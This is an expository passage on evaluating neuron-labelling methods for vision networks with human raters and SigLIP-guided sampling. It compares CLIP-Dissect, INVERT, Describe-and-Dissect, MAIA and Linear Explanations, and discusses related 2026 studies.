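In 2025, Oikarinen's group reduced the cost of human ratings by using a model to choose the most informative images. The final version of that study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), gives more cautious figures. It estimates that raters make errors in 23% of cases rather than 13%, and that the whole procedure cuts costs by a factor of about 40 rather than 150. One fifth of the sampling is now uniform, so any image can be selected even if the model that guides the sampling would not have picked it.

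At an error rate of 23%, even agreement among raters is weak evidence for a rare concept. The researchers therefore combine the ratings with a prior probability using Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior is 5% and all three raters mark the concept as present. Each vote multiplies the odds by 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, so the probability rises to 66%. If only two of them do, the probability is 15%, though a majority vote would still count the concept as present.

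The study compared five ways of labelling units. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose from a list of concepts, while Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA use language models to write a description. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it could use only one. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, guided the sampling. The 2025 version gives these mean correlations for ResNet-50, with 100 units per method in the two columns with raters:

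| Labelling method | SigLIP alone | Raters, SigLIP prior | Raters, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.211 | 0.178 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.182 | 0.150 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.126 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.166 | 0.158 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.122 |

Oikarinen and colleagues were surprised that the methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. They suggest that these methods use only the images that produce the strongest activations, and therefore produce descriptions too specific to fit weaker activations. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations.

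They also write that the order of the methods stays the same between automatic and human scoring. That holds for the vision transformer they tested, but not quite for ResNet-50, where Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second as SigLIP's influence on the score decreases. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the order of the middle methods is uncertain. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to find its labels, which could give it an advantage when SigLIP helps score them. It still comes first with a uniform prior, though its lead over Describe-and-Dissect is then small.

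The researchers left *Network Dissection* out of the human study because its correlation in the automatic comparison was only 0.124 on ResNet-50. Formulas from Mu and Andreas's method reached 0.140. Both methods use the Broden dataset, which lacks the animal species that matter to an ImageNet network, and the researchers say such methods might do better on networks trained on Places. Even the best method reached only about 0.2 in the human study, so a single concept usually describes a small part of what a unit does.

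Other papers from 2026 still rely on selected or generated images. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model was given the 20 images that activated a unit most strongly, with heatmaps showing where the unit fired, and judged whether it responds to one feature or several. The paper checks whether the number of images matters and adds a prediction task on held-out examples, but the judgement doesn't cover weaker activations. *LINE* (2026) scores each proposed label by a unit's mean activation on images generated for that label, so the score doesn't drop if the unit also responds to other things.

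*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also tests whether a unit distinguishes the generated images from unrelated ones. A separate score, calculated on real photographs, measures whether the activation rises with SigLIP's estimate of how strongly the concept is present. This score covers weaker activations and needs no human labels, but it depends on SigLIP recognising the concept. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) ranks its own method above *Network Dissection*, CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and three others by "mean Activation Rate", which also needs no human labels. This ranking and the one from the human study use different measures, so a method's rank in one is weak evidence of its rank in the other.
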